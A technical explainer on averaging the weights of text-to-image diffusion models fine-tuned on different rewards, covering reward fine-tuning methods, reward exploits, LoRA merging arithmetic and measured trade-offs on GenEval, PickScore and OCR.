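# Weight interpolation between diffusion models fine-tuned on different rewards

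## Fine-tuning image generators on rewards, and why the rewards conflict

Weight interpolation between reward-tuned diffusion models adjusts what a text-to-image generator is good at after training. Developers fine-tune several copies of one pretrained generator, the base model. Each copy, called an expert, is trained on a different reward, an automatic image score used as a proxy for what people want, such as a prediction of how attractive viewers will find the picture. Averaging the experts' weights gives a new model of the same size, and changing each expert's share of the average (its interpolation coefficient, λ) moves the new model between the experts' strengths without further training. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and called the averaged model a "rewarded soup".

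### From noise to image

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in steps. Pretraining takes an image x₀ from a captioned collection, draws Gaussian noise ε, and mixes the two:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so xₜ is almost pure noise at late steps. A neural network receives xₜ, t and the caption, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error between its output and the true ε. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backward through a few dozen steps. At each step it subtracts a portion of the noise that the network predicts, and many samplers also add a little fresh noise.

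Flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev use a simpler mixture, xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁, where x₁ is the noise and t runs from 0 to 1. Their network predicts the velocity x₁ − x₀, the direction in which the mixture moves as t grows. To make an image, the sampler follows that velocity from the noise back to the picture, usually in short straight steps, which *OP-GRPO* (2026) calls an explicit Euler solver. Sampling is deterministic once the initial noise is drawn.

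Both designs use the same set of weights at every step. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, switched off the tuned part of a model for ten steps at a time and found that the early steps mostly determine what the picture contains, while the late steps determine its fine detail. Changing the weights can therefore alter both content and detail.

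### Three ways to raise a reward

Reward-weighted training stays closest to pretraining. The generator makes images for a list of prompts, the reward function scores them, and the generator trains on them with the ordinary noise-prediction loss, giving more weight to the images that scored well. A common weight is proportional to exp(k · r), where r is the reward and k a positive constant; a cruder version keeps only the images that score above a threshold. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) points out that this method maximises the expected reward very approximately, because the noise-prediction loss only bounds the probability of an image.

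If the reward is a differentiable neural network, training can follow its gradient from the score to the pixels and back through the denoising steps to the weights. ReFL, the first such method for diffusion models, backpropagates through one step, and DRaFT through a fixed number. Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through every step, and within two training epochs the model collapsed, producing the same image for every prompt. They prevented the collapse by choosing the number of steps at random each time. None of these methods suits rewards that count objects or letters, because a count gives no useful gradient.

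Backpropagation through the whole chain also needs a lot of memory, about a terabyte for Stable Diffusion by Prabhudesai and colleagues' estimate. They reduced this partly by using LoRA adapters, which recur throughout the work on averaging. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W of size d × k and adds to it the product BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small. Training changes only A and B. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with r = 8, that means 16,000 trainable parameters instead of a million. Over the whole of Stable Diffusion, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 800,000 parameters instead of 800 million. BA starts at zero, so training begins at the base model, and afterwards one can add BA into W and run the result as an ordinary model. LoRA halved the memory, and recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them brought it down to 15 gigabytes.

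Policy-gradient methods need nothing from the reward except its value. Black and colleagues' version, DDPO, treats each denoising step as a decision. The state is the prompt c, the step number and the current noisy image; the action is the next, slightly cleaner image; the reward arrives only when the picture is finished. Because the sampler adds Gaussian noise at each step, the probability of every action has an exact formula, and training moves the weights along

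E[ Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

which makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. With file size and predicted beauty as rewards, DDPO reached higher scores than reward-weighted training for the same number of scored images.

Flow-matching models were difficult to train this way because their sampler is deterministic and so lacks the randomness needed for exploration. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added noise at each step and corrected the velocity to keep the distribution of xₜ unchanged at every t. The method samples a group of images for each prompt and normalises each image's reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Ten denoising steps were enough for the training images, though the finished model still uses forty. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method raised accuracy on GenEval, a test of object counts,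 colours and positions, from 63% to 95%.

A model trained long enough on a reward alone tends to lose its other abilities. To limit this, training usually includes a KL penalty, which means it maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the tuned model's output distribution has moved from the base model's, so a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the base model. In Flow-GRPO each step is Gaussian, and the divergence reduces to the squared distance between the tuned and base velocities, multiplied by a factor that depends on t and the noise level.

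In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty largely prevented a loss of picture quality. Their GenEval expert reached 0.95 on its own reward with or without the penalty, but on a separate set of general prompts, its DeQA picture-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. Black and colleagues had been more doubtful about such penalties. Citing earlier work, they suggested that a KL term might do no more than stopping training early would, and they chose their own stopping points by hand. Liu and colleagues' result is evidence against that view for flow models, since the penalised run reached the same reward as the unpenalised one. However, it needed longer training to do so, and they reported that some prompts still produced inflated scores.

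### What the recurring rewards measure

Aesthetic predictors estimate how highly people would rate the look of an image. The most common one, the LAION predictor, is a small model on top of CLIP, a network that maps pictures and texts into a shared space. It was trained on 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10, and most of the top-rated images were artworks. When Black and colleagues tuned a generator on it, naturalistic animal pictures turned into artistic drawings, which is good or bad depending on what the user asked for. As *ReNO* (2024) notes, the predictor never receives the prompt, so it doesn't penalize an attractive picture of the wrong thing. Three other aesthetic predictors appear later in this report: ava and cafe, which Rame and colleagues used as rewards for a diffusion model, and VILA, which is usually used to check results.

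PickScore does take the prompt as input. It is a CLIP model fine-tuned on a large set of human choices between two images made from the same prompt, and its single score mixes fidelity to the prompt with visual quality. A one-point difference is large, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 21.72 on Liu and colleagues' test prompts and an expert trained on PickScore scores only about 23.4. Because the score mixes the two qualities, it can rise when images follow the prompt more closely or when they only look better.

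*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests whether images match their prompts. Its 553 prompts, built from templates such as "a photo of a/an [COLOR] [OBJECT]", cover single objects, pairs, counts from two to four, colours, relative positions, and pairs in which each object has its own colour. An object detector identifies, counts and locates the objects, and CLIP then classifies the colour of each cropped object. An image passes only if every element is right. Liu and colleagues replaced this pass/fail score with a graded reward for training. The reward for counts is 1 minus the relative error, while part of the reward for colours and positions depends on the right number of objects.

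GenEval agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. Its detector is known to make errors on objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and clip art. These errors have become more noticeable with newer generators. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5, a general-purpose AI model, to recheck 227 of EPIC's images that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them. This suggests that many of the failures that remain when scores are near the top of the scale are detector errors, but the audit gives no overall error rate because it covers only rejected images and relies on another model's judgement. GenEval also doesn't measure whether an image is pleasant or realistic.

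The OCR reward scores only the lettering in an image. The prompts in Liu and colleagues' set-up request a sign with specified words, and a text reader extracts the text from the generated image. The reward is max(1 − Nₑ/N, 0), where N is the number of characters requested and Nₑ is the smallest number of single-character edits needed to turn the rendered text into the requested text. A sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" scores 0.75.

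### Exploits and held-out scores

An exploit is a feature of the images that raises the reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure. Black and colleagues found one when they tuned a generator to draw the right number of animals. They had LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, describe each picture, and based the reward on how well the description matched the prompt. After tuning, one image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA's descriptions followed the writing in the picture, so the generator was rewarded for garbled lettering instead of correct counting.

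People can spot a reward exploit by looking at a few images, but to check thousands, researchers use a held-out score that none of the fine-tuned models was trained on. If the held-out score rises with the reward, the improvement is probably real. If the reward rises and the held-out score does not, the model has likely found an exploit. Black and colleagues saw the two scores diverge when they tuned on ImageReward, a predictor of human preference, and checked the results with the LAION aesthetic predictor. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score had begun to drop within 25,000 reward queries. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that the reward and held-out PickScore rose together at first, but over long training PickScore stalled or declined while the images acquired unrequested people and an anime look. *DiffExp* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2025) takes a rise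 in an unseen ImageReward score as evidence that its gains were not just inflated rewards.

The check works only to the extent that the two scores have different weaknesses. PickScore, the preference score HPS and the LAION predictor are all built on CLIP. Liu and colleagues suspected that this kind of overlap explained why their PickScore expert still did well on other quality scores without a KL penalty, although its images had lost their variety. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested the scores themselves in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They assembled 202 pairs of images, one sound and one with a visible structural defect such as a distorted object, and recorded how often each score ranked the sound image higher, counting a tie as half. The rate was 68% for ImageReward and 53% for HPS, while the aesthetic predictor's 42% was worse than chance.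 A reward based on an object detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the pairs. A model could therefore produce many images with structural defects and still score well on most of these measures.

### Why one run settles only one trade-off

The rewards conflict because they favour different pictures. Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro, which builds images piece by piece and is not a diffusion model, on several rewards in turn. Tuning on HPS led to saturated colours and busy backgrounds, and the model became less accurate on the contents of the prompt. With a detector reward, it made plain scenes with the objects in the middle, and its aesthetic and preference scores fell. Flow models can behave the same way. When Liu and colleagues trained their GenEval expert without the KL penalty, its PickScore on general prompts fell from 22.34 to 21.16.

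That loss disappeared when the penalty was used, and the conflict that remains between well-regularised experts is milder. *MapReduce LoRA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how experts trained with Flow-GRPO scored on each other's rewards. The GenEval expert raised GenEval from 0.68 to 0.93 but barely changed PickScore, from 21.78 to 21.85. The PickScore expert reached 23.36 on PickScore but only 0.76 on GenEval. Neither expert lowered the other's reward, but a user who wants both accurate and attractive images would have to give up much of one gain with either expert.

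The Pareto front is the set of models with the best available trade-offs, where no reward can rise without another falling. No user has reason to prefer a model off the front, since some other model scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The choice among models on the front depends on how much the user values each reward. In practice nobody knows the true front, so researchers compare the fronts that different training procedures reach.

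Joint training is the direct way to look for points on the Pareto front. Developers choose weights μ₁, …, μₙ that sum to one and train a single model on the combined reward μ₁R₁ + … + μₙRₙ, which is called multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). They can also mix counting prompts, text-rendering prompts and general prompts in one training run. Chen and colleagues object that the easiest reward tends to dominate such mixtures and leaves the harder ones under-trained.

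Even a well-balanced run yields only one model for one preference, because the weights μ are fixed before training starts. A user with a different preference, or one whose preference changes after seeing the results, needs another run. A few runs won't cover everyone, because a small change in preference can change the best solution a great deal, as Rame and colleagues stress. Covering the possible weights in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four.

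Averaging could replace these runs with one per reward, so two, three or four in total. The developer trains the experts separately, then sets the trade-off by choosing λ, which requires generating and scoring some test images for each candidate value. The developer can even postpone this choice until a particular user has stated a preference. Averaging works only if the averaged weights still form a working generator, which is far from obvious. A neural network is not a linear function of its weights, so the midpoint between two good models could produce noise.

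## How the weights of separately tuned models are combined

To make a rewarded soup from a base model with weights θ₀, a developer averages the experts' weights θ₁, …, θₙ parameter by parameter:

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1

If a certain weight is 0.30 in the first expert and 0.50 in the second, shares of 0.25 and 0.75 set it to 0.45.

### Training the experts

In their image experiment, Rame and colleagues started from a 2.2-billion-parameter diffusion model and generated 10,000 images from captions in the COCO photo collection. For each reward, they kept the higher-scoring half of the images. They rescaled the scores so that the lowest-scoring remaining image had weight 0 and the average weight was 1, then trained for 4,000 steps with the reward-weighted loss. Only the reward differed between runs.

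Fine-tuning changed only the cross-attention layers, through which the caption influences the picture, and the bias and scale parameters. Together these make up about 10% of the weights. The other 90% are identical in every tuned model, so averaging leaves them at their base-model values.

### Choosing λ

The most general way to choose λ is to search. Rame and colleagues draw candidate values at random, build the soup for each, generate validation images and keep the candidate that scores best on the user's criterion. That criterion doesn't have to be one of the training rewards or a weighted sum of them. They give each caption the same starting noise in every model, so that differences in noise don't favour one value of λ.

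A fixed grid also works. Chen and colleagues tried eleven values of λ for each pair of rewards and thirteen combinations for three rewards. They tested each combination on 553 GenEval cases, 2,048 PickScore cases and 1,018 OCR cases, or about 47,000 cases for one three-reward grid. The scores are noisy, as they note, so the best of thirteen will tend to be a little too high. A developer should therefore score the chosen soup again on fresh prompts.

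If a user can state how much they value each reward as proportions μ₁, …, μₙ, the developer may be able to skip the search and set λ = μ. Rame and colleagues tested this rule on an image-captioning model, and both the rule and the search came close to the best available result.

The rule assumes that the rewards are equally sensitive to changes in the weights. Rame and colleagues work out a simplified case in which each reward falls with the squared distance from its own expert:

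Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖²

The best shares are then proportional to μᵢηᵢ. If the first reward falls three times as fast as the second, the best shares for a user who values them equally are 0.75 and 0.25.

The constant ηᵢ depends on the reward's units, which can have a large effect. For two experts, ηᵢ is proportional to how far reward i drops from its own expert to the other. For Chen and colleagues' GenEval and PickScore experts, these drops are 0.17 in GenEval and 1.51 in PickScore. A user who values one raw point of each score equally should then give the GenEval expert a share of only 0.17/(0.17 + 1.51), or about 10%. If the developer first divides each reward by its drop, equal preferences give equal shares. Real rewards are not exactly quadratic, so λ = μ on rescaled rewards is a sensible first guess, which the developer can correct using a few test images.

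### What it costs

The training runs, one per reward, exchange no data, so they can run at the same time on separate machines. Chen and colleagues' three experts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took 4,100, 4,500 and 1,600 steps, and with enough hardware the developer waits only for the longest run. Adding a reward requires one more run, and the existing experts can still be used. Rame and colleagues compared this approach with joint training by averaging the user's reward over all possible preferences between two rewards. Joint training needed many more than two runs to match interpolating between the two experts.

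The developer has to store the base model and the weights that fine-tuning changed or added for each expert. In Rame and colleagues' image experiment, that is about 220 million parameters per expert, or 440 megabytes at two bytes each. One of Prabhudesai and colleagues' LoRA adapters takes 1.6 megabytes. The soups need no storage, because the developer can rebuild any of them from the experts and λ.

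Generating an image with the merged model takes the same amount of compute as with the base model. Running all n experts at each denoising step and averaging their outputs instead takes n times as much. In the captioning experiments, averaging two models' predictions scored better than averaging their weights, but required twice the compute at inference.

### Averaging as adding changes to the base

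Let Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ be the change that training made to expert i. Substituting θᵢ = θ₀ + Δᵢ into the average gives

θ(λ) = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)θ₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + … + λₙΔₙ = θ₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + … + λₙΔₙ

because the shares sum to one. A soup is therefore the base model plus a fraction of each expert's change. With three experts at equal shares, each change enters at a third of its strength, which is one reason to expect a soup to score below each expert on that expert's own reward.

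In this form the coefficients no longer have to sum to one. Calling them c₁, …, cₙ, the general formula is

θ₀ + Σ cᵢΔᵢ = (1 − Σ cᵢ)θ₀ + Σ cᵢθᵢ

Coefficients of 0.3 and 0.3 leave a share of 0.4 for the base model, so the result is a weighted average of the three models. Coefficients of 1 and 1 add both changes at full strength and give the base model a share of −1. Adding the changes rather than the whole models is important because summing 0.3θ₁ + 0.3θ₂ without the base term would shrink every pretrained weight to 60% of its value, including weights that no expert had changed.

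Adding the base model to the weight average helped Rame and colleagues' captioning model little, reaching only a small part of the range of trade-offs. Adding a jointly trained model helped more and improved on averages of the two experts alone. Rame and colleagues suggest training a few such models when the budget allows more runs than there are rewards, because an intermediate model may help connect experts that are far apart.

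One coefficient can also be negative while the two still sum to one. The pair (1.5, −0.5) gives θ₁ + 0.5(θ₁ − θ₂), a point on the line through both experts but beyond the first. Rame and colleagues tried such values in captioning and concluded that a negative coefficient can be used to lower a reward deliberately. This could be useful when an expert has learned something unwanted. For images, however, they reported only λ between 0 and 1.

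### Two ways to average LoRA adapters

With LoRA, "averaging the weights" can mean two different operations. A layer in expert i has the weight matrix W + BᵢAᵢ, so the model's behaviour depends on Aᵢ and Bᵢ only through their product. Implementations often multiply this product by a constant α/r, which is 2 in Chen and colleagues' settings; here Bᵢ includes the constant.

Averaging the full matrices of two experts gives

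λ(W + B₁A₁) + (1 − λ)(W + B₂A₂) = W + λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂

Averaging the products BᵢAᵢ is therefore exactly the same as averaging full weights. If the developer averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately and multiplies the results, the update becomes

[λB₁ + (1 − λ)B₂] · [λA₁ + (1 − λ)A₂] = λ²B₁A₁ + (1 − λ)²B₂A₂ + λ(1 − λ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

When the A and B matrices are averaged separately at λ = 0.5, each expert's own update has a coefficient of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The remaining terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, combine one matrix from each adapter. A compresses the layer's input into r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. In B₁A₂, B₁ is applied to the numbers produced by A₂, a combination that neither training run used. The problem grows with the number of experts. With three experts weighted equally, each expert's own update has a coefficient of 1/9 instead of 1/3,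 and there are six cross terms.

Subtracting the second result from the first gives the error in closed form:

λ(1 − λ)(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

The coefficient of B₁A₁ in this difference is λ − λ², that of B₂A₂ is (1 − λ) − (1 − λ)², and both equal λ(1 − λ). The error is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1, so checking that each expert still works doesn't reveal which operation the software performs. It is also zero when the experts have the same A or the same B. Anyone with both adapters can compute its size directly.

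A small example shows the difference between averaging the products and averaging the factors. Let B₁ be the column (1, 0) and A₁ the row (1, 0), so that B₁A₁ = diag(1, 0), the matrix with 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let B₂ be the column (0, 1) and A₂ the row (0, 1), so that B₂A₂ = diag(0, 1). At λ = 0.5, the product average is diag(0.5, 0.5). Averaging the factors gives a column (0.5, 0.5) and a row (0.5, 0.5), whose product has 0.25 in every entry. For the input (1, 0), the product average adds (0.5, 0) to the output and the factor average adds (0.25, 0.25). With the factor average, the first input therefore affects the second output, which it does in neither expert.

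The factor average also depends on how the adapters store the same update. If we write the two updates with r = 2, taking B₁ = A₁ = diag(1, 0) and B₂ = A₂ = diag(0, 1), the products BᵢAᵢ stay the same. The cross terms that caused the unwanted mixing are now zero, but the factor average is diag(0.25, 0.25), which is half the proper strength.

In the most extreme case, A₂ = −A₁ and B₂ = −B₁. The minus signs cancel in the product, so the two adapters are functionally identical, and any sensible average should return the same adapter. Averaging the factors instead gives (2λ − 1)² B₁A₁, which is a quarter of the update at λ = 0.75 and zero at λ = 0.5, leaving only the base model. A developer who plotted the reward against λ would see it fall to the base model's level at λ = 0.5 and might wrongly conclude that these two experts cannot be averaged.

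There is no strong reason for trained adapters to line up, though they are unlikely to be exact mirror images. By default, A starts from random numbers and B from zero, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation. Experts that start from different random A matrices will generally extract different numbers from the input, and in a different order. Starting all experts from the same A should reduce the error. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, so A doesn't change at the first step, because B is zero, and A₁ − A₂ may still be small after short training. Freezing a shared A throughout training would eliminate the error but make the experts less flexible.

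### Which form developers use

The two papers that average LoRA adapters of reward-tuned image generators don't specify whether they average the stored factor matrices or the weight updates obtained by multiplying those factors. Prabhudesai and colleagues write αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are "the LoRA weights". Chen and colleagues' pseudocode computes a weighted sum of adapters φᵢ and then merges it into the base model. In both papers, the symbols could refer to either the factors or the updates. Chen and colleagues' released model, SHI Labs' *SD3.5M-MapReduce-LoRA-merge-k4*, doesn't show which they averaged, because it is in the format of PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, which can hold the result of either operation.

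Library documentation gives some reason to suspect factor averaging. In AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the manual of another adapter library, the formula for the default option, "linear", applies the coefficients to A and B separately. PEFT also has a linear option, and Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* implies that it works on the factors, because it describes a different option, svd, as working on the product "instead of" the individual matrices. Developers who choose "linear" to get the ordinary average of two models may therefore get something else.

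This affects how much one can conclude from a low-scoring soup of LoRA experts. If the developer averaged the products, the low score is evidence against weight interpolation for those experts. If the developer averaged the factors, the cross terms and weakened updates may have caused some of the shortfall, and full-weight averaging might have done better.

Negative coefficients make factor averaging worse. With a single adapter and a coefficient of −1, the linear formula gives (−B)(−A) = BA, so it adds the update it was meant to subtract. AdapterHub offers a variant that puts the minus sign on B alone and uses the coefficient's absolute value for A. This corrects the sign but not the strength, since a coefficient of −0.5 subtracts only a quarter of the update. Another possible fix is to weight both factors by √λᵢ instead of λᵢ, which gives each expert's own update the right coefficient but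 doubles the coefficient of the cross terms at the midpoint from 0.25 to 0.5.

### Exact merges and compressed ones

The simplest correct method is to multiply out each BᵢAᵢ, add the λ-weighted products to W, and save an ordinary model. A service that needs many values of λ can leave the adapters separate and compute

Wx + λB₁(A₁x) + (1 − λ)B₂(A₂x)

for each input x. This is also exact, and for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with r = 8 each adapter adds only 1.6% to the layer's multiplications.

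Concatenation packs the same sum into a single adapter. The developer places λB₁ and (1 − λ)B₂ side by side in a wider B and stacks A₁ on top of A₂ in a taller A. Their product is λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂, with no cross terms. Unlike factor averaging, which needs matrices of the same shape, concatenation works for adapters of different ranks. The merged adapter's rank is the sum of the original ranks, so three of Chen and colleagues' rank-32 adapters would make one of rank 96.

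A singular value decomposition (SVD) can make the merged adapter smaller. It splits the averaged product into rank-one pieces ordered by size, and the developer keeps only the largest ones. In PEFT, the developer can choose the final rank, which Hugging Face says defaults to the highest rank among the adapters. The operation needs a lot of GPU memory.

Compression can remove an expert with a small share. With the two rank-one adapters from the example above and λ = 0.6, the product average is diag(0.6, 0.4). Cutting it to rank one leaves diag(0.6, 0), which contains nothing from the second expert. Larger adapters should lose less when a few large components make up most of their updates. Setting the final rank to the sum of the original ranks avoids any loss.

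### Merges that are not plain averages

Two experts may change the same parameter in opposite directions, and averaging them then largely cancels both changes. TIES, a merging method designed for this problem, first removes redundant changes, then chooses one sign for each parameter, and finally averages only the changes with that sign, according to Hugging Face's *Model merging* guide. Suppose three experts change a parameter by 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5. The positive changes outweigh the negative one, so TIES averages 0.6 and 0.2 to get 0.4, while a plain average gives 0.1.

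Avoiding cancellation isn't clearly an improvement for trade-offs between rewards. If one reward favours more of some visual quality and another favours less, cancellation may serve a user who wants a compromise. The first step of TIES can also alter an expert even when that expert's share is 100%. A soup made this way doesn't lie on the straight line between its parent models, so evidence about that line doesn't apply to it.

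DARE, which developers often use before TIES, sets a random subset of each expert's weight changes to zero and scales up the rest. At a drop rate of 90%, a change of 0.02 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 0.2 otherwise, so its expected value stays the same. Because each expert has fewer non-zero changes, changes from different experts overlap less often.

PEFT can apply TIES to the LoRA factors or to their products, and the choice matters. The mirror-image adapters produce identical models, but their factors have opposite signs in every entry, so the signs would conflict everywhere in a vote on A and B but agree everywhere in a vote on the products.

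Each parameter can also have its own coefficient. Rame and colleagues point out that a single λ for the whole network is restrictive, because one reward may depend heavily on a parameter that hardly affects another reward. In their quadratic analysis, an expert's best share varies by parameter and grows with the sensitivity of that expert's reward to the parameter. An existing method estimates these sensitivities with the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to each parameter. Rame and colleagues thought it promising to combine this method with rewarded soups, but saw the computation needed to estimate the Fisher information for billions of parameters as the main obstacle. Their image experiments, like those of Prabhudesai and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues, use one coefficient per expert for the whole network.

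## What trade-offs have been measured

### Two aesthetic rewards in 2023

The first rewarded soup of image generators traded off two aesthetic predictors, ava and cafe. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned one model on ava, which was trained on human ratings of 250,000 images, and another on cafe, which was trained on only 3,500 real-life and anime images. Their base model performed about as well as Stable Diffusion on COCO captions. It scored 30.0 to Stable Diffusion's 30.2 on CLIPScore, which measures how well images match their text, and 19.0 to 19.1 on FID, which measures realism (lower is better). For the test, each model generated 1,000 images from held-out captions.

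Training on ava also raised the cafe score, but the cafe expert did poorly on ava. The soups' scores formed a curve above both the straight line between the two experts and the results of joint training. Soups with a cafe share of 0.1 or 0.2 beat the ava expert on ava, so even a user who cared only about ava would have done better with a soup. Rame and colleagues repeated their captioning experiment with different random seeds but report no such repeat for images, so chance may explain part of this improvement.

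The soup scored higher than joint training with two rewards, but lower when Rame and colleagues added a third. The third reward came from a detector that estimates how likely an image is to be safe by comparing its CLIP embedding with those of a list of unsafe words. The researchers suspect that this reward works against the other two, because the detector flags low-quality images less often. For such cases they suggest training one model jointly on all the rewards, fine-tuning the experts from that model, and averaging their weights.

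### Early mixtures of LoRA adapters

Prabhudesai and colleagues also tested two conflicting rewards. They trained one adapter on the LAION aesthetic predictor and another on compressibility, which favours images that make small JPEG files. Since file size has no usable gradient, they trained a CLIP model to predict the compressibility reward and used the gradient of its predictions. They report scores for the two adapters and for one mixture, at λ = 0.5.

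| Model | Aesthetic score | Compressibility score | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressibility expert | 5.32 | 8.32 | 6.82 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.5 | 6.61 | 7.92 | 7.27 |
| Aesthetic expert | 7.13 | 5.57 | 6.35 |

The mixture exceeded the midpoint between the two experts' scores on both rewards, which would be 6.23 for aesthetics and 6.95 for compressibility. Prabhudesai and colleagues point out that its average score is the best of the three models. A plain average means little by itself because the two scores have different units, but the mixture also has the highest weighted average whenever aesthetics gets between about 24% and 82% of the total weight.

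However, these experts may not have moved far from the base model. The aesthetic expert scored 7.13 here, while the same method reached 8.71 on new animal names after 100 epochs. The gap could come from different prompts or from shorter training, since Prabhudesai and colleagues stopped some aesthetic runs at the seventh epoch to keep the images faithful to their prompts. They also didn't train a single model on both rewards, so we can't tell from the table whether averaging works better than joint training.

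In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), the paper that introduced DRaFT, Clark, Vicol and colleagues mixed two adapters, one trained on PickScore and the other on HPSv2, a version of the preference score HPS. They gave each adapter its own coefficient and didn't require the coefficients to sum to one. The mixed models' images were more saturated and detailed than the base model's, and combined the styles of the two adapters. The evidence consists of image grids without scores.

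Multiplying a single adapter by a number below one is equivalent to averaging the expert with the base model. Varying this number changed the images smoothly from the base model's style to the expert's. This scaling worked better against overfitting to a reward than a KL penalty or early stopping.

Clark and colleagues also trained a joint model on PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, with weights of 10, 2 and 0.05. The weights differ so much because the rewards' gradients differ in size. They chose the weights by trying a few settings and looking at the images, and they didn't compare this model with the mixtures. Their procedure shows that the quality of a joint baseline depends partly on how much effort goes into tuning it.

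### Three rewards on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX

The most detailed measurements come from Chen and colleagues, who trained experts on GenEval, PickScore and OCR with Flow-GRPO. They used rank-32 adapters on the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and rank-64 adapters on the attention and feed-forward layers of FLUX.1-dev. The FLUX expert for GenEval trained for 2,700 steps, and the other two trained for 1,250 steps each. The KL penalty β was 0.04 for GenEval and OCR on both models. For PickScore, it was 0.01 on Stable Diffusion and zero on FLUX.

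The table gives the scores of the base models, the experts, the one-shot soups with equal shares, and two kinds of jointly trained model.

| Model | SD 3.5 M: GenEval | PickScore | OCR | FLUX: GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.68 | 21.784 | 0.601 | 0.67 | 22.006 | 0.573 |
| GenEval expert | 0.93 | 21.852 | 0.654 | 0.90 | 22.057 | 0.692 |
| PickScore expert | 0.76 | 23.359 | 0.716 | 0.70 | 23.566 | 0.723 |
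| OCR expert | 0.68 | 21.800 | 0.934 | 0.68 | 21.997 | 0.971 |
| Equal-share soup | 0.79 | 22.276 | 0.805 | 0.77 | 22.503 | 0.868 |
| Joint training, mixed data | 0.91 | 22.067 | 0.942 | 0.88 | 22.026 | 0.932 |
| Joint training, mixed data and rewards | 0.67 | 21.834 | 0.641 | 0.88 | 22.112 | 0.952 |

Both soups improve on their base model in all three scores, but they fall well short of the experts. The shortfall is easier to compare across rewards as a share of the expert's gain:

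share kept = (soup − base) / (expert − base)

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the soup kept 44% of the gain on GenEval, 31% on PickScore and 61% on OCR. On FLUX, the figures were 43%, 32% and 74%. The two models differ in architecture and in how long their experts trained, so the similarity suggests that the share of the gain kept depends mainly on the rewards.

Much of the pattern follows from how the experts affect each other's rewards. If a soup scored exactly the average of its three experts, it would keep a third of each expert's gain plus a third of whatever the other two add to that reward. The other two experts barely raise PickScore, and the soup keeps close to a third of the PickScore expert's gain, as expected. On Stable Diffusion, the GenEval expert raised OCR from 0.601 to 0.654 and the PickScore expert raised it to 0.716, so the soup would be expected to keep 50% of the OCR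 expert's gain. It kept more than that, possibly because the OCR reward can't exceed 1 and the last increases in adapter strength therefore add little.

Within GenEval, the soup lost the most on object position, the base model's weakest skill. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium placed objects in the requested positions only 23% of the time. The GenEval expert raised this to 93%, but the soup reached only 43%, or 29% of the gain. In counting, where the base model already scored 55%, the soup kept 55% of the gain. The FLUX soup also did poorly on position, keeping only 18% of the gain. On spatial relations, this soup is much closer to the base model than a user would expect from its overall GenEval score.

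Giving one expert a larger share recovers most of that expert's gain. On Stable Diffusion, raising the GenEval expert's share to 0.8, with 0.1 for each of the others, brought GenEval to 0.90, but OCR fell to 0.704 and PickScore to 21.993. Using fewer experts also helps. An equal soup of only the GenEval and PickScore experts scored 0.85 on GenEval and 22.549 on PickScore, both higher than the equal three-expert soup. Changing the shares to 0.7 for the GenEval expert and 0.3 for the PickScore expert raised GenEval to 0.90 and lowered PickScore to 22.232.

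Chen and colleagues also applied the method to video. They tuned separate HunyuanVideo adapters for visual quality and motion quality, both scored by the VideoAlign reward models, for about 200 steps each. They tested the models on 1,024 held-out prompts with four videos per prompt. The base model scored 3.25 on visual quality and 0.95 on motion quality. The visual-quality adapter scored 4.37 and 1.20, the motion-quality adapter 3.80 and 1.66, and an equal-weight merge of the two adapters 4.13 and 1.43.

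The video soup therefore kept 79% of the visual gain and 68% of the motion gain, far more than the image soups kept. These figures don't show that video models are easier to average, because each expert had already improved the other's reward considerably, and the soup's scores are almost exactly the average of the two experts' scores. There are only two video rewards, and they conflict less than the image rewards do. Chen and colleagues had no joint-training baseline for video.

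### The same rewards with joint training

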